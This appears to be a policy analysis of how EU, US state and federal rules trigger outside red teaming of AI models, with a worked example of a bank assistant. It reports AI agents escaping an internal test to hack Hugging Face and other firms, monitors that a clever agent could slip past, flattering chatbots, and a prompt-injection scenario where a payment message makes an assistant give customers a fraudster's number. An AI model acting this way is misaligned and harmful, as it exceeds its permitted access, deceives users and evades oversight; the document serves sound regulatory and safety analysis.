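Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of a covered model.

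Article 55's testing requirement does not specify who must do the testing, but the Code does. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission published the Code in July 2025 and accepts it as an adequate way for signatories to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign must still satisfy Article 55 and show this by other means. In September 2026 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

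The Code normally doesn't apply to deployers. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only providers of models with systemic risk and excludes AI systems built on those models. The hotel chain therefore has no duties under the Code, even if its assistant runs on a covered model. OpenAI is both provider and deployer, so it must also monitor its models inside ChatGPT. Other EU rules, such as those for the financial sector, may still require a deployer to test.

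Two provisions help the chain indirectly, though neither will get its refund tool tested. Providers must consider the software they can reasonably foresee customers building around a model. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, companies that build on a model can also complain to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, if they think the model's provider has broken the Act.

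### From a change to an outside test

Before releasing a model, a signatory prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, explaining why it considers the systemic risks acceptable. The report must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This requirement is useful because the provider has to write down some of its triggers before it knows which later updates it will want to release. Brundage and colleagues proposed much the same requirement for audits.

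Measure 7.6 of the chapter requires a new report when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its explanation. The chapter lists five kinds of examples.

| Ground for reassessment | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| A condition named in the report has occurred | The provider relied on a filter, and somebody publishes a way around it |
| The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer | A chat model gains a browser |
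| The model's use, or the products that contain it, have changed | Customers start running a chat model as an unsupervised agent |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one | A competitor's agents break into another company |
| Better test methods or other new evidence cast doubt on old results | A larger budget reveals much stronger hacking ability, as in AISI's tests |

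Under Measure 1.2, each of these grounds requires a full risk assessment. The provider identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It does not have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid. For example, if a new tool makes a model better at hacking but no more useful to someone making a biological weapon, the provider can reuse the earlier biological evaluation.

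Unless an exemption applies, Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent evaluators, in addition to the provider's own staff, to evaluate the model for the risk in question. The required "model evaluations" include benchmarks as well as red teaming. But if the provider relies on safeguards to keep a risk acceptable, the evaluations must also check whether those safeguards withstand jailbreaks and similar attacks, which in practice usually means red teaming.

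When the provider deliberately changes a model, it must finish the reassessment before customers receive the change. This is the most valuable of these rules because it stops a company from releasing a change before testing it. When something else prompts the reassessment, such as an incident, the provider only has to act within "a reasonable amount of time". The model can stay on the market meanwhile unless the provider finds the risk is no longer acceptable.

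The chapter also requires providers to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model is unchanged, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or qualifies for the safety exemption described below.

Between full assessments, providers run lighter checks at points they choose, based for example on time, computing power used in training, or the number of people with access. The checks can be automated and don't have to involve outsiders, but if the results are worrying, the provider must investigate further. These checks are very important because outsiders get involved only after the provider has noticed a change and judged it material.

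### When a provider can do without outsiders

The broader exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have gone through the full assessment. The provider must also know it well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. Appendix 2.2 then sets three tests for the new model:

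- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, ignoring minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

The provider applies the exemption tests separately to each risk, so a model might be exempt for biology but not for hacking. This is a sensible way to avoid testing a small, cheap version of a well-studied model from scratch.

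The last test is weak because it covers only differences the provider knows about, and outsiders are useful largely for finding differences the provider has missed. For example, a provider that compared models like o3-mini and o4-mini only on ordinary benchmarks could easily have exempted the one that was weaker under attack.

Small increases in risk could also add up, because the chapter does not clearly prevent a provider from using one exempted model as the reference for the next. However, it requires a wide safety margin.

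A reference model can lose its status, for instance because of an incident. A provider that relied on it then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped, which is a long time for a model in use.

The other exemption applies when a provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then treat the lack of outside evidence as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify its use of the exemption in the Model Report.

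This exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a provider could also fail to find one because it offered terms that an independent organisation would refuse. SecureBio, for example, will not let a developer remove unfavourable findings. The AI Office should therefore ask for the terms a provider offered as well as the advertisement.

### What the evaluators should receive

The chapter defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and reaches its conclusions free from the provider's control. A single fixed fee probably doesn't create dependence, but a firm that earned most of its income from one developer probably wouldn't qualify. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic might at least raise questions about its independence. Evaluators also need relevant expertise, good information security and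 an agreement to protect any confidential material they receive.

External evaluators should get enough access, information, computing power and engineering support to do the work properly. Where appropriate, this includes the model's written reasoning, its system prompt, earlier test results and a version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. This is separate from the 20 business days for the public call, so a provider that started looking for evaluators only once its model was finished might need both periods, or about eight weeks.

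Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio had four. OpenAI has signed the Code, but these figures alone do not show that it broke its commitments. The Code gives 20 days as an example, not a minimum. An evaluator with its tests ready may need less time, and OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators, such as AISI, for some risks. Still, the gap is wide enough that the AI Office could reasonably ask OpenAI to explain it.

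Providers must describe in the Model Report what access and resources the outside evaluators had, include or link to any available reports from them, and state whether and how their findings influenced the decision to release the model. The AI Office should therefore be able to find out whether AISI's findings affected Astra's release. The public may not be able to, because providers only have to publish summaries of their Model Reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

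Measure 3.5 adds a duty that begins after release and does not depend on a triggering event. The provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The provider must also publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not train its models on their tests without permission, and it normally cannot delay their publications for more than 30 business days.

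The provider also promises not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, if they follow basic rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing private data. This is close to the safe harbor that Longpre, Appel and their co-authors wanted, but it seems to protect only people the provider has accepted as evaluators. Uninvited researchers, like those who found EchoLeak, could still face a lawsuit. Measure 3.5 lets outsiders who can pay for the work pursue questions the provider never thought to ask, but it does not guarantee that anyone will test anything in particular.

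### Three changes run through the chain

Suppose a signatory retrains its chat model to sound warmer, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o before the Code existed. Further training requires reassessment only if it materially changes the model and undermines the provider's explanation of why the risks are acceptable. A provider that expects a subtle change will probably decide that the training doesn't meet these conditions. It could also claim the exemption, because the benchmark scores and known safeguards would look the same. The update would then reach users without external testing.

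A lighter check could change this outcome if it measured flattery and found a large increase. Flattery would still fit poorly under the four compulsory risks, since the chapter describes manipulation as a strategic attempt to distort what people believe or do. But the provider should also consider further risks, including those to public mental health. If it concluded that a very agreeable model used by hundreds of millions of people posed such a systemic risk, it would need outside evaluators before release. The Code would therefore require outside evaluation of such an update only if somebody at the company was already looking for the problem.

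A new browser tool is much more likely to lead to an outside test. Suppose the provider lets its best model act in a browser where the user is logged in to other services. Access to additional tools is one of the chapter's examples, and because the change is deliberate, the provider must reassess the model before making it. The exemption probably wouldn't cover cyberattacks and loss of control, because the browser gives the model new ways to act, and outside evaluators would then have to examine both. Biology is less clear, but SecureBio's results for ChatGPT agent suggest web access can matter there too, so the provider should not assume its earlier result still applies.

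Those evaluators might never try the most likely attack on an ordinary user, in which instructions on a web page cause the agent to forward a private email. A stolen inbox seriously affects its owner, but a single case is not a systemic risk. The provider should commission a separate test for prompt injection, as Anthropic did for its browser extension, whether or not the Code requires one. The Code places no duty on the hotel chain if it adds a browser to its own assistant, but if thousands of customers do so, the provider may have to reassess the model because its use has changed.

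In the third case, a competitor's agents break into an outside company during a test, and the provider has a model with materially similar abilities, tendencies and tools. The provider must consider whether the incident undermines its own safety argument. If that argument assumed that an isolated test environment would contain such a model, it is now in doubt, and the provider would need to reassess the risks of loss of control and cyberattacks, with outsiders involved. If the provider can show that its own isolation would have stopped the attack, it may not have to do anything more.

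This trigger is a good one because a similar rule might have led AISI, which the Code does not bind, to rethink its own tests after the Hugging Face attack. But a provider can use only the information it has to judge whether a competitor's model is similar, and METR's account of what OpenAI's agents were trying to do came out more than six weeks after the attack ended.

The competitor also has to report the incident to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The time limit depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

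| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. On this timetable, OpenAI, which linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, would have had until 25 July to send its first report. These reports go to the authorities, so other providers may learn nothing from them unless the authorities pass on a warning.

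### Objections to outside access

Developers worry that outside access will expose valuable secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI had this worry when they negotiated with embedded evaluators. The concern is most serious for a version without safeguards, which could do real damage if malicious people obtained it.

To guard against leaks, the chapter lets a provider give fewer people access to the riskiest version of a model, apply stricter security to it and keep it on the provider's own premises or hardware. These measures should make leaks much less likely, but a provider could also use strict entry criteria to keep out its harshest critics. Because the provider must publish the criteria, outsiders have some chance of noticing this.

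Testing can also be dangerous, and a provider may halt it, as Anthropic did with external cyber evaluations. Neither exemption in Appendix 3.5 covers a provider that stops external testing because the test environment is unsafe. Such a signatory should delay the release or find a safer method, such as the simulated internet AISI used for Astra. This is inconvenient but right, because an unsafe test environment is hardly evidence that a model needs less scrutiny.

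Signing the Code is voluntary, and its commitments on external testing go beyond Article 55, whose testing requirement does not mention outsiders. A company that refuses to sign must still persuade the AI Office that its own testing is good enough, and the office has started asking about external evaluation.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Enforcement for older models starts a year later, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explained.

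The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed in October that external evaluation was among the subjects.

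*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The Commission was reportedly investigating the two companies because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Virkkunen had not named any company when she described the requests in Dublin.

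By then a third developer, Google, had disclosed a similar incident. It said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers reach in such cases, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt.

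Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing out of the EU's reach, according to Constantin. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also say that current rules do not cover research, testing and development. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier's reply that the law applies from the testing phase if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

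The answer matters most for models that companies never plan to release, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office might be unable to demand an outside evaluation of such a model, however dangerous. Signatories have promised to assess risks during development as well as after release, but it is uncertain whether the office could enforce that promise beyond the limits of the Act.

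Where the law does apply, the office can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers, according to Mondaq. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in the EU. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedure, in force since 10 August, for obtaining access to a model and appointing independent experts. The office can therefore have outside experts test a model even if the provider never commissioned a test.

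The AI Office may struggle to do this quickly. It has about 125 staff, which Benifei told the news agency AFP was nowhere near enough for the risks. After US export control orders, the EU also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and an official admitted that this could happen again. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a panel of 60 outside experts that the office can draw on. The Commission says the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. But the only enforcement reported so far is requests for information, a preliminary step that may not lead to formal proceedings.

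### Changes to high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 43, the provider must repeat the system's conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The provider can often do the assessment itself, so the rule does not necessarily lead to outside red teaming.

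The rule covers finished systems, so it can apply to organisations that the Code does not cover. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. According to Help Net Security, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The hotel chain's booking assistant is probably not high-risk. If the chain also used a model to rank job applicants, an unplanned change to how it ranked them could require a new assessment once the rules apply.

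## American demands: state laws, attorneys general and the White House accord

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. A few states set rules on testing the most advanced models, and companies also face pressure from state attorneys general, who can sue them, and from a voluntary accord with the White House. Illinois is the only state that will require leading developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the audit may not involve attacking the model.

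### What the state laws require

The laws in California, New York and Illinois follow the same pattern. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois closely copied the definitions and thresholds in SB 53 and in New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The hotel chain has no duties under any of the three laws because it does not train frontier models.

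California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to review it every year. The state counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That excludes much of what outside testers look for, such as an agent that forwards one user's private email.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must also publish a report on it. In California, a large developer must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it can truthfully answer that none were.

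Illinois goes further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed in July 2026. The act requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

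Under the Illinois audit requirement, the auditor determines whether a developer is following its own stated protocols, according to the law firm Akerman. If those protocols promise red teaming before every launch, the auditor can ask for proof that it happened, but a developer can pass with less red teaming if its protocols promise less. DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, a description that could mislead readers into expecting the auditor to test the model.

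The framework must at least address third-party evaluations, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A developer therefore has to mention outside testers, but it might say only that it will use them where appropriate. Stelling and colleagues found many such phrases in existing company policies, and their vagueness would make it hard for an auditor to tell whether a company had broken its promise.

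Two California bills are instead meant to shape the market for outside assessment. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI products, and developers who volunteered for certification would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, but only for audits required by another law.

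| Measure | Who is covered | What sets off the duty | Is an outsider required? | Must the outsider attack the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The calendar, for a yearly audit from 2028; a new or substantially modified model, for a report | For the audit, but not for the report | No, the audit checks compliance |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | A new or substantially modified model, for a report; the calendar, for a review of the framework | No | No |
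| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | No | No |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Developers who volunteer | An application for certification | Yes | Depends on the certifying body |
| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | Auditors | An audit required by another state law | It creates no new audits | No |

The Illinois row shows the important difference from the EU's Code of Practice. Under the Code, a material change can oblige the provider to bring in outside evaluators. In Illinois, a change only triggers a report that the developer can write alone, and outside review is required once a year regardless of what has changed.

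### A change in the week after the audit

Suppose an auditor finishes its yearly review of a developer on 1 March 2028 and finds that the developer followed its framework. On 8 March the developer lets its model act in a browser without asking users to approve each step. If this counts as a substantial modification, the developer must publish a report first, but it doesn't have to let anyone outside the company test the new feature. The next audit could be almost a year away, and until then customers may see the favourable audit and assume it covers the browser feature.

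Even the next audit might not reveal the problem. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own procedure when it removed the approval step. If the procedure required an internal review and staff held one, the developer would pass, although a hidden instruction on a web page might still make the agent forward a user's email.

These products can change a lot in a year. OpenAI replaced the model behind chat-latest three times between late June and early October 2026. An auditor who approved the company's repair of its research environment on 6 July, shortly before the Hugging Face attack, would have been wrong within 48 hours.

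Yearly audits are better suited to things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a launch. They can also check whether a developer's triggers work. The auditor could pick 20 changes at random from a full list of the past year's, then check whether the developer assessed each one and called in outsiders when its framework required it. METR similarly used a random sample to find out how many records were missing from its Hugging Face investigation.

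This kind of sampling would give staff a reason to take small changes seriously, but it might uncover a skipped test 11 months too late. A law can get outsiders to examine a change before customers receive it only if the change itself triggers the review.

### The dispute over mandatory assessment

Supporters of the Illinois audit argue that publishing a safety framework achieves little if nobody checks whether the company follows it. Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way to verify that companies do, and compares the result to "buyer beware". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a wider shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

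California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies before the Hugging Face attack, which is a good argument for compliance audits in particular. If the allegation is true, this is the kind of failure an auditor could have found by comparing the policies with what staff did, without attacking any system.

Two of the companies the law will cover also supported it. ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* reports that OpenAI praised the bill for setting clear expectations. An Anthropic official said it would formalise several measures that leading developers already followed voluntarily. This suggests that the law will not be a great burden, but also that it may change little at the companies already doing the most.

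Another reason for the companies to support a moderate bill was that large developers would rather follow one set of rules than 50. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to create a "de facto" national standard by passing similar laws in several states. The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, and some advocates called it only a first step.

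Illinois's extra requirement makes that standard less uniform, and Levi and colleagues describe the law as adding to a patchwork of state rules. Cost is a weaker objection, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lightest of their proposed audits would cost $300,000 to $600,000, at most about 0.12% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. Finding enough competent auditors by 2028 may be harder than paying them, because METR and similar organisations are already stretched.

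The most useful criticism comes from people who take outside assessment seriously but worry about bad design. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation, compares several models: audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify products, a single testing organisation, government approval before release, and evaluators embedded in companies. It warns that a poorly built system could overlook the most consequential ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

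An audit scheme limited to product launches would have missed the model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Illinois partly avoids this problem by requiring a developer's framework to also address risks from using models inside the company.

Illinois does less well on the second. Its law is aimed at catastrophes, so auditors have little reason to check whether a chatbot encourages lonely users' delusions, even if it does so with thousands of people, one at a time. The legislature may have had good reasons to start with the worst dangers, but a company shouldn't present a favourable Illinois audit as evidence that its chatbot is safe for vulnerable users.

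The third warning applies especially to voluntary certification like SB 813's. Suppose a developer gets a certificate for a chat model, then connects the model to users' email. If the certificate still helps the developer in court after an email leak, the public has lost some of its protection because of a test done before the model had access to email. A certificate should at least lapse when the developer makes a material change, and the developer should not be the only judge of what is material.

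The Center for Democracy and Technology gives the example of a poorly designed law that New York City passed in 2021. It requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The example shows that an audit requirement achieves little if the law leaves out most of the systems or questions that matter, though not that mandatory assessment must fail. A yearly compliance audit has a similar gap because it doesn't test whether the current model resists attack.

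### Letters from attorneys general

State attorneys general can act without a new statute because they enforce general consumer protection laws. Their demands usually follow reports of harm. In August 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 44 others wrote to 12 AI companies after reports of sexually inappropriate conversations between chatbots and children. The attorneys general warned that the companies would be held accountable, according to *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, from the California Attorney General's Office. That document does not mention any demand for outside testing.

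In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general sent a much more specific letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, about chatbots that flattered users or encouraged their delusions. The attorneys general wanted independent audits to look for such behaviour. They also wanted academic and civil society groups to be able to test systems before release, without retaliation, and to publish their findings without the company's approval. They asked the companies to commit to these and other measures by 16 January 2026.

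As written, this request went further than any of the three state laws because it called for outsiders to examine the system itself, before launch, for a harm that ordinary users had suffered. Their freedom to publish would have mattered too, since OpenAI had overruled concerns its own staff had raised privately about GPT-4o.

The letter was not binding, and OpenAI later met its demands only in part. In 2026 the company tested GPT-5.5 Instant in long conversations with simulated users, but it ran those tests itself. Its November agreements with embedded assessors still allow it to request redactions, and none is mainly about flattery. By then at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had harmed children, given dangerous medical advice or encouraged paranoia, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face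 Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

The Hugging Face attack prompted another demand in August 2026, when a coalition of 15 states called on OpenAI for greater transparency (City & State PA, *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack*, 2026). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. That word was misleading, since the agents had escaped from an internal evaluation. This matters when choosing a remedy, because a rule about testing before release would not have applied.

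### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta's office opened an investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November it sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by handing over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

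The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safety practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by many people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's argument that careless testing endangers companies, government bodies and people online more than it benefits society.

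California's complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, although it told the state about more than 80, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). International Business Times UK points out that the larger figure counts cases OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor.

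OpenAI's admissions support part of the state's case. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that, after the attack, the company acknowledged it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. The complaint is less reliable on how OpenAI learned of its role. It suggests that OpenAI found out because Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI says it traced the attack to its own agents and then told Hugging Face.

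OpenAI answered that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems, but similar failures elsewhere would be a poor defence if OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions.

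California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court found that both defendants committed one violation each in 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. Still, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter much more than the penalties.

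Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Neither the complaint's title nor press accounts of the suit name outside testing as a remedy. A court order or a settlement could still require an independent check. American regulators have often settled data breach cases on terms that require regular outside assessments.

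If the court orders a test, it should start with the isolated environment where OpenAI runs its hacking evaluations. The state's central allegation is that testing itself endangered the public, so an order simply to test the models more could repeat the problem. Outside testers could attack the environment before OpenAI runs any more hacking evaluations there, and again after each major change to it.

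### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred promises to binding rules. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

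The accord sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team check that the controls work, brings in an outside assessor, and has an independent committee of its board oversee the other layers. The third layer commits companies to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

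The word "or" gives companies a lot of freedom. An auditor might read the company's procedures and confirm that a monitor was switched on, while an evaluator might try to get a malicious agent past it. Both could claim to have assessed whether the monitor operates as intended, but only the evaluator would have tested whether it can be beaten. METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on instructions to restrain those models (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Safeguards like these need to be attacked in testing, because a monitor can run as designed and still miss a clever agent.

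The accord also lets the companies choose the auditor and testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. It does not require a new assessment after a change or an incident. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI has already presented its four embedded assessors as part of its commitments under the accord.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for industry standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord says that turning its steps into law may make sense later.

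California's suit might give such promises some legal weight sooner. If the court accepts that misleading the public about safeguards breaks the Unfair Competition Law, a signatory that advertises outside assessments it never arranged could face a similar claim. This is uncertain because the accord's wording on outsiders is vague, which makes it hard to prove a promise false.

The same law could apply to a deployer. The hotel chain has no duties under SB 53 and has not signed the accord, but if it operates in California it must not mislead customers there. Suppose it tells guests that independent experts have tested its assistant, then lets the assistant issue refunds without having it retested. The claim was true when the chain made it, but guests could now reasonably think that the experts had tested the assistant's ability to issue refunds too. The chain should state which version the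 experts tested and when, or remove the claim until they have tested the new one.

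## A worked schedule for a bank's assistant

American rules mostly let deployers decide when to test, but European Union financial law requires banks to test the computer systems they depend on. This example follows an invented bank in the euro area that launches a customer assistant in March, and its dates, test results and costs are also invented. Over the following year, the bank faces six events, and for each it must choose between no new test, a regression test and outside red teaming.

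The assistant answers questions about the bank's products and, for logged-in customers, about their balances and recent transactions. An outside provider supplies the model. The bank's own software fetches the account data, and only for the logged-in customer. At launch the assistant can't move money or display links.

Strangers can still get text to the assistant, because it reads payment messages when it summarises transactions. Anyone who knows a customer's account number can send that customer one cent with a message of up to 140 characters. A criminal could use the message to instruct the assistant to say that the account is blocked and the customer must call a certain number. If the assistant follows the instruction, it gives the customer a fraudster's phone number in the bank's name.

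### What financial law requires

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Articles 24 to 27 set its testing rules.

| Duty | Who or what it covers | How often | Who may test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate tests | Systems that support critical or important functions | At least yearly | Independent testers, internal or external |
| Vulnerability assessment before deployment | Central securities depositories and central counterparties, which keep securities markets running | Every deployment of applications or components that support such functions | Independent testers, internal or external |
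| Threat-led penetration test | Institutions chosen by their supervisor | At least every three years, unless the supervisor changes the interval | External testers at least every third time; always external for significant banks |

A function is critical or important if, roughly, its failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. For the yearly tests, DORA lists methods ranging from questionnaires to penetration testing and lets the bank choose suitable ones, so a bank could probably meet this duty without anyone trying to trick the model.

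In a threat-led penetration test, the testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the institution. They work on live systems and cover several or all of its critical functions, including any it has outsourced. The invented bank counts as significant, and its supervisor has chosen it for these tests, so it must hire external testers. Article 27 requires testers to be insured and to have expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming. It does not require experience with language models, so the bank would have to add that requirement itself.

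An unofficial guide to these tests, DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, gives a minimum of 12 weeks for the attacks. The attackers then have four weeks to report, and there is a ten-week window for a joint exercise with the bank's defenders. Even if the last two periods overlap, the test can take about five months. It also examines systems that are already live, so it cannot replace a test before launch.

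### How far the rules reach an assistant

DORA has no special rules for language models. *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), a non-binding guide to technology risks from AI by Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, explains how the general rules apply. It treats the model as software and the whole AI system as part of the bank's technology, so the ordinary duties apply. BaFin expects stronger protection for AI that supports critical functions than for a self-service assistant that people fully supervise and that plays no part in decisions.

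The bank's assistant falls in between, because nobody checks its answers before customers read them. At launch, the bank can reasonably decide that no critical function depends on the assistant, since customers can find the same information in the banking app. If it does, the yearly duty doesn't apply yet.

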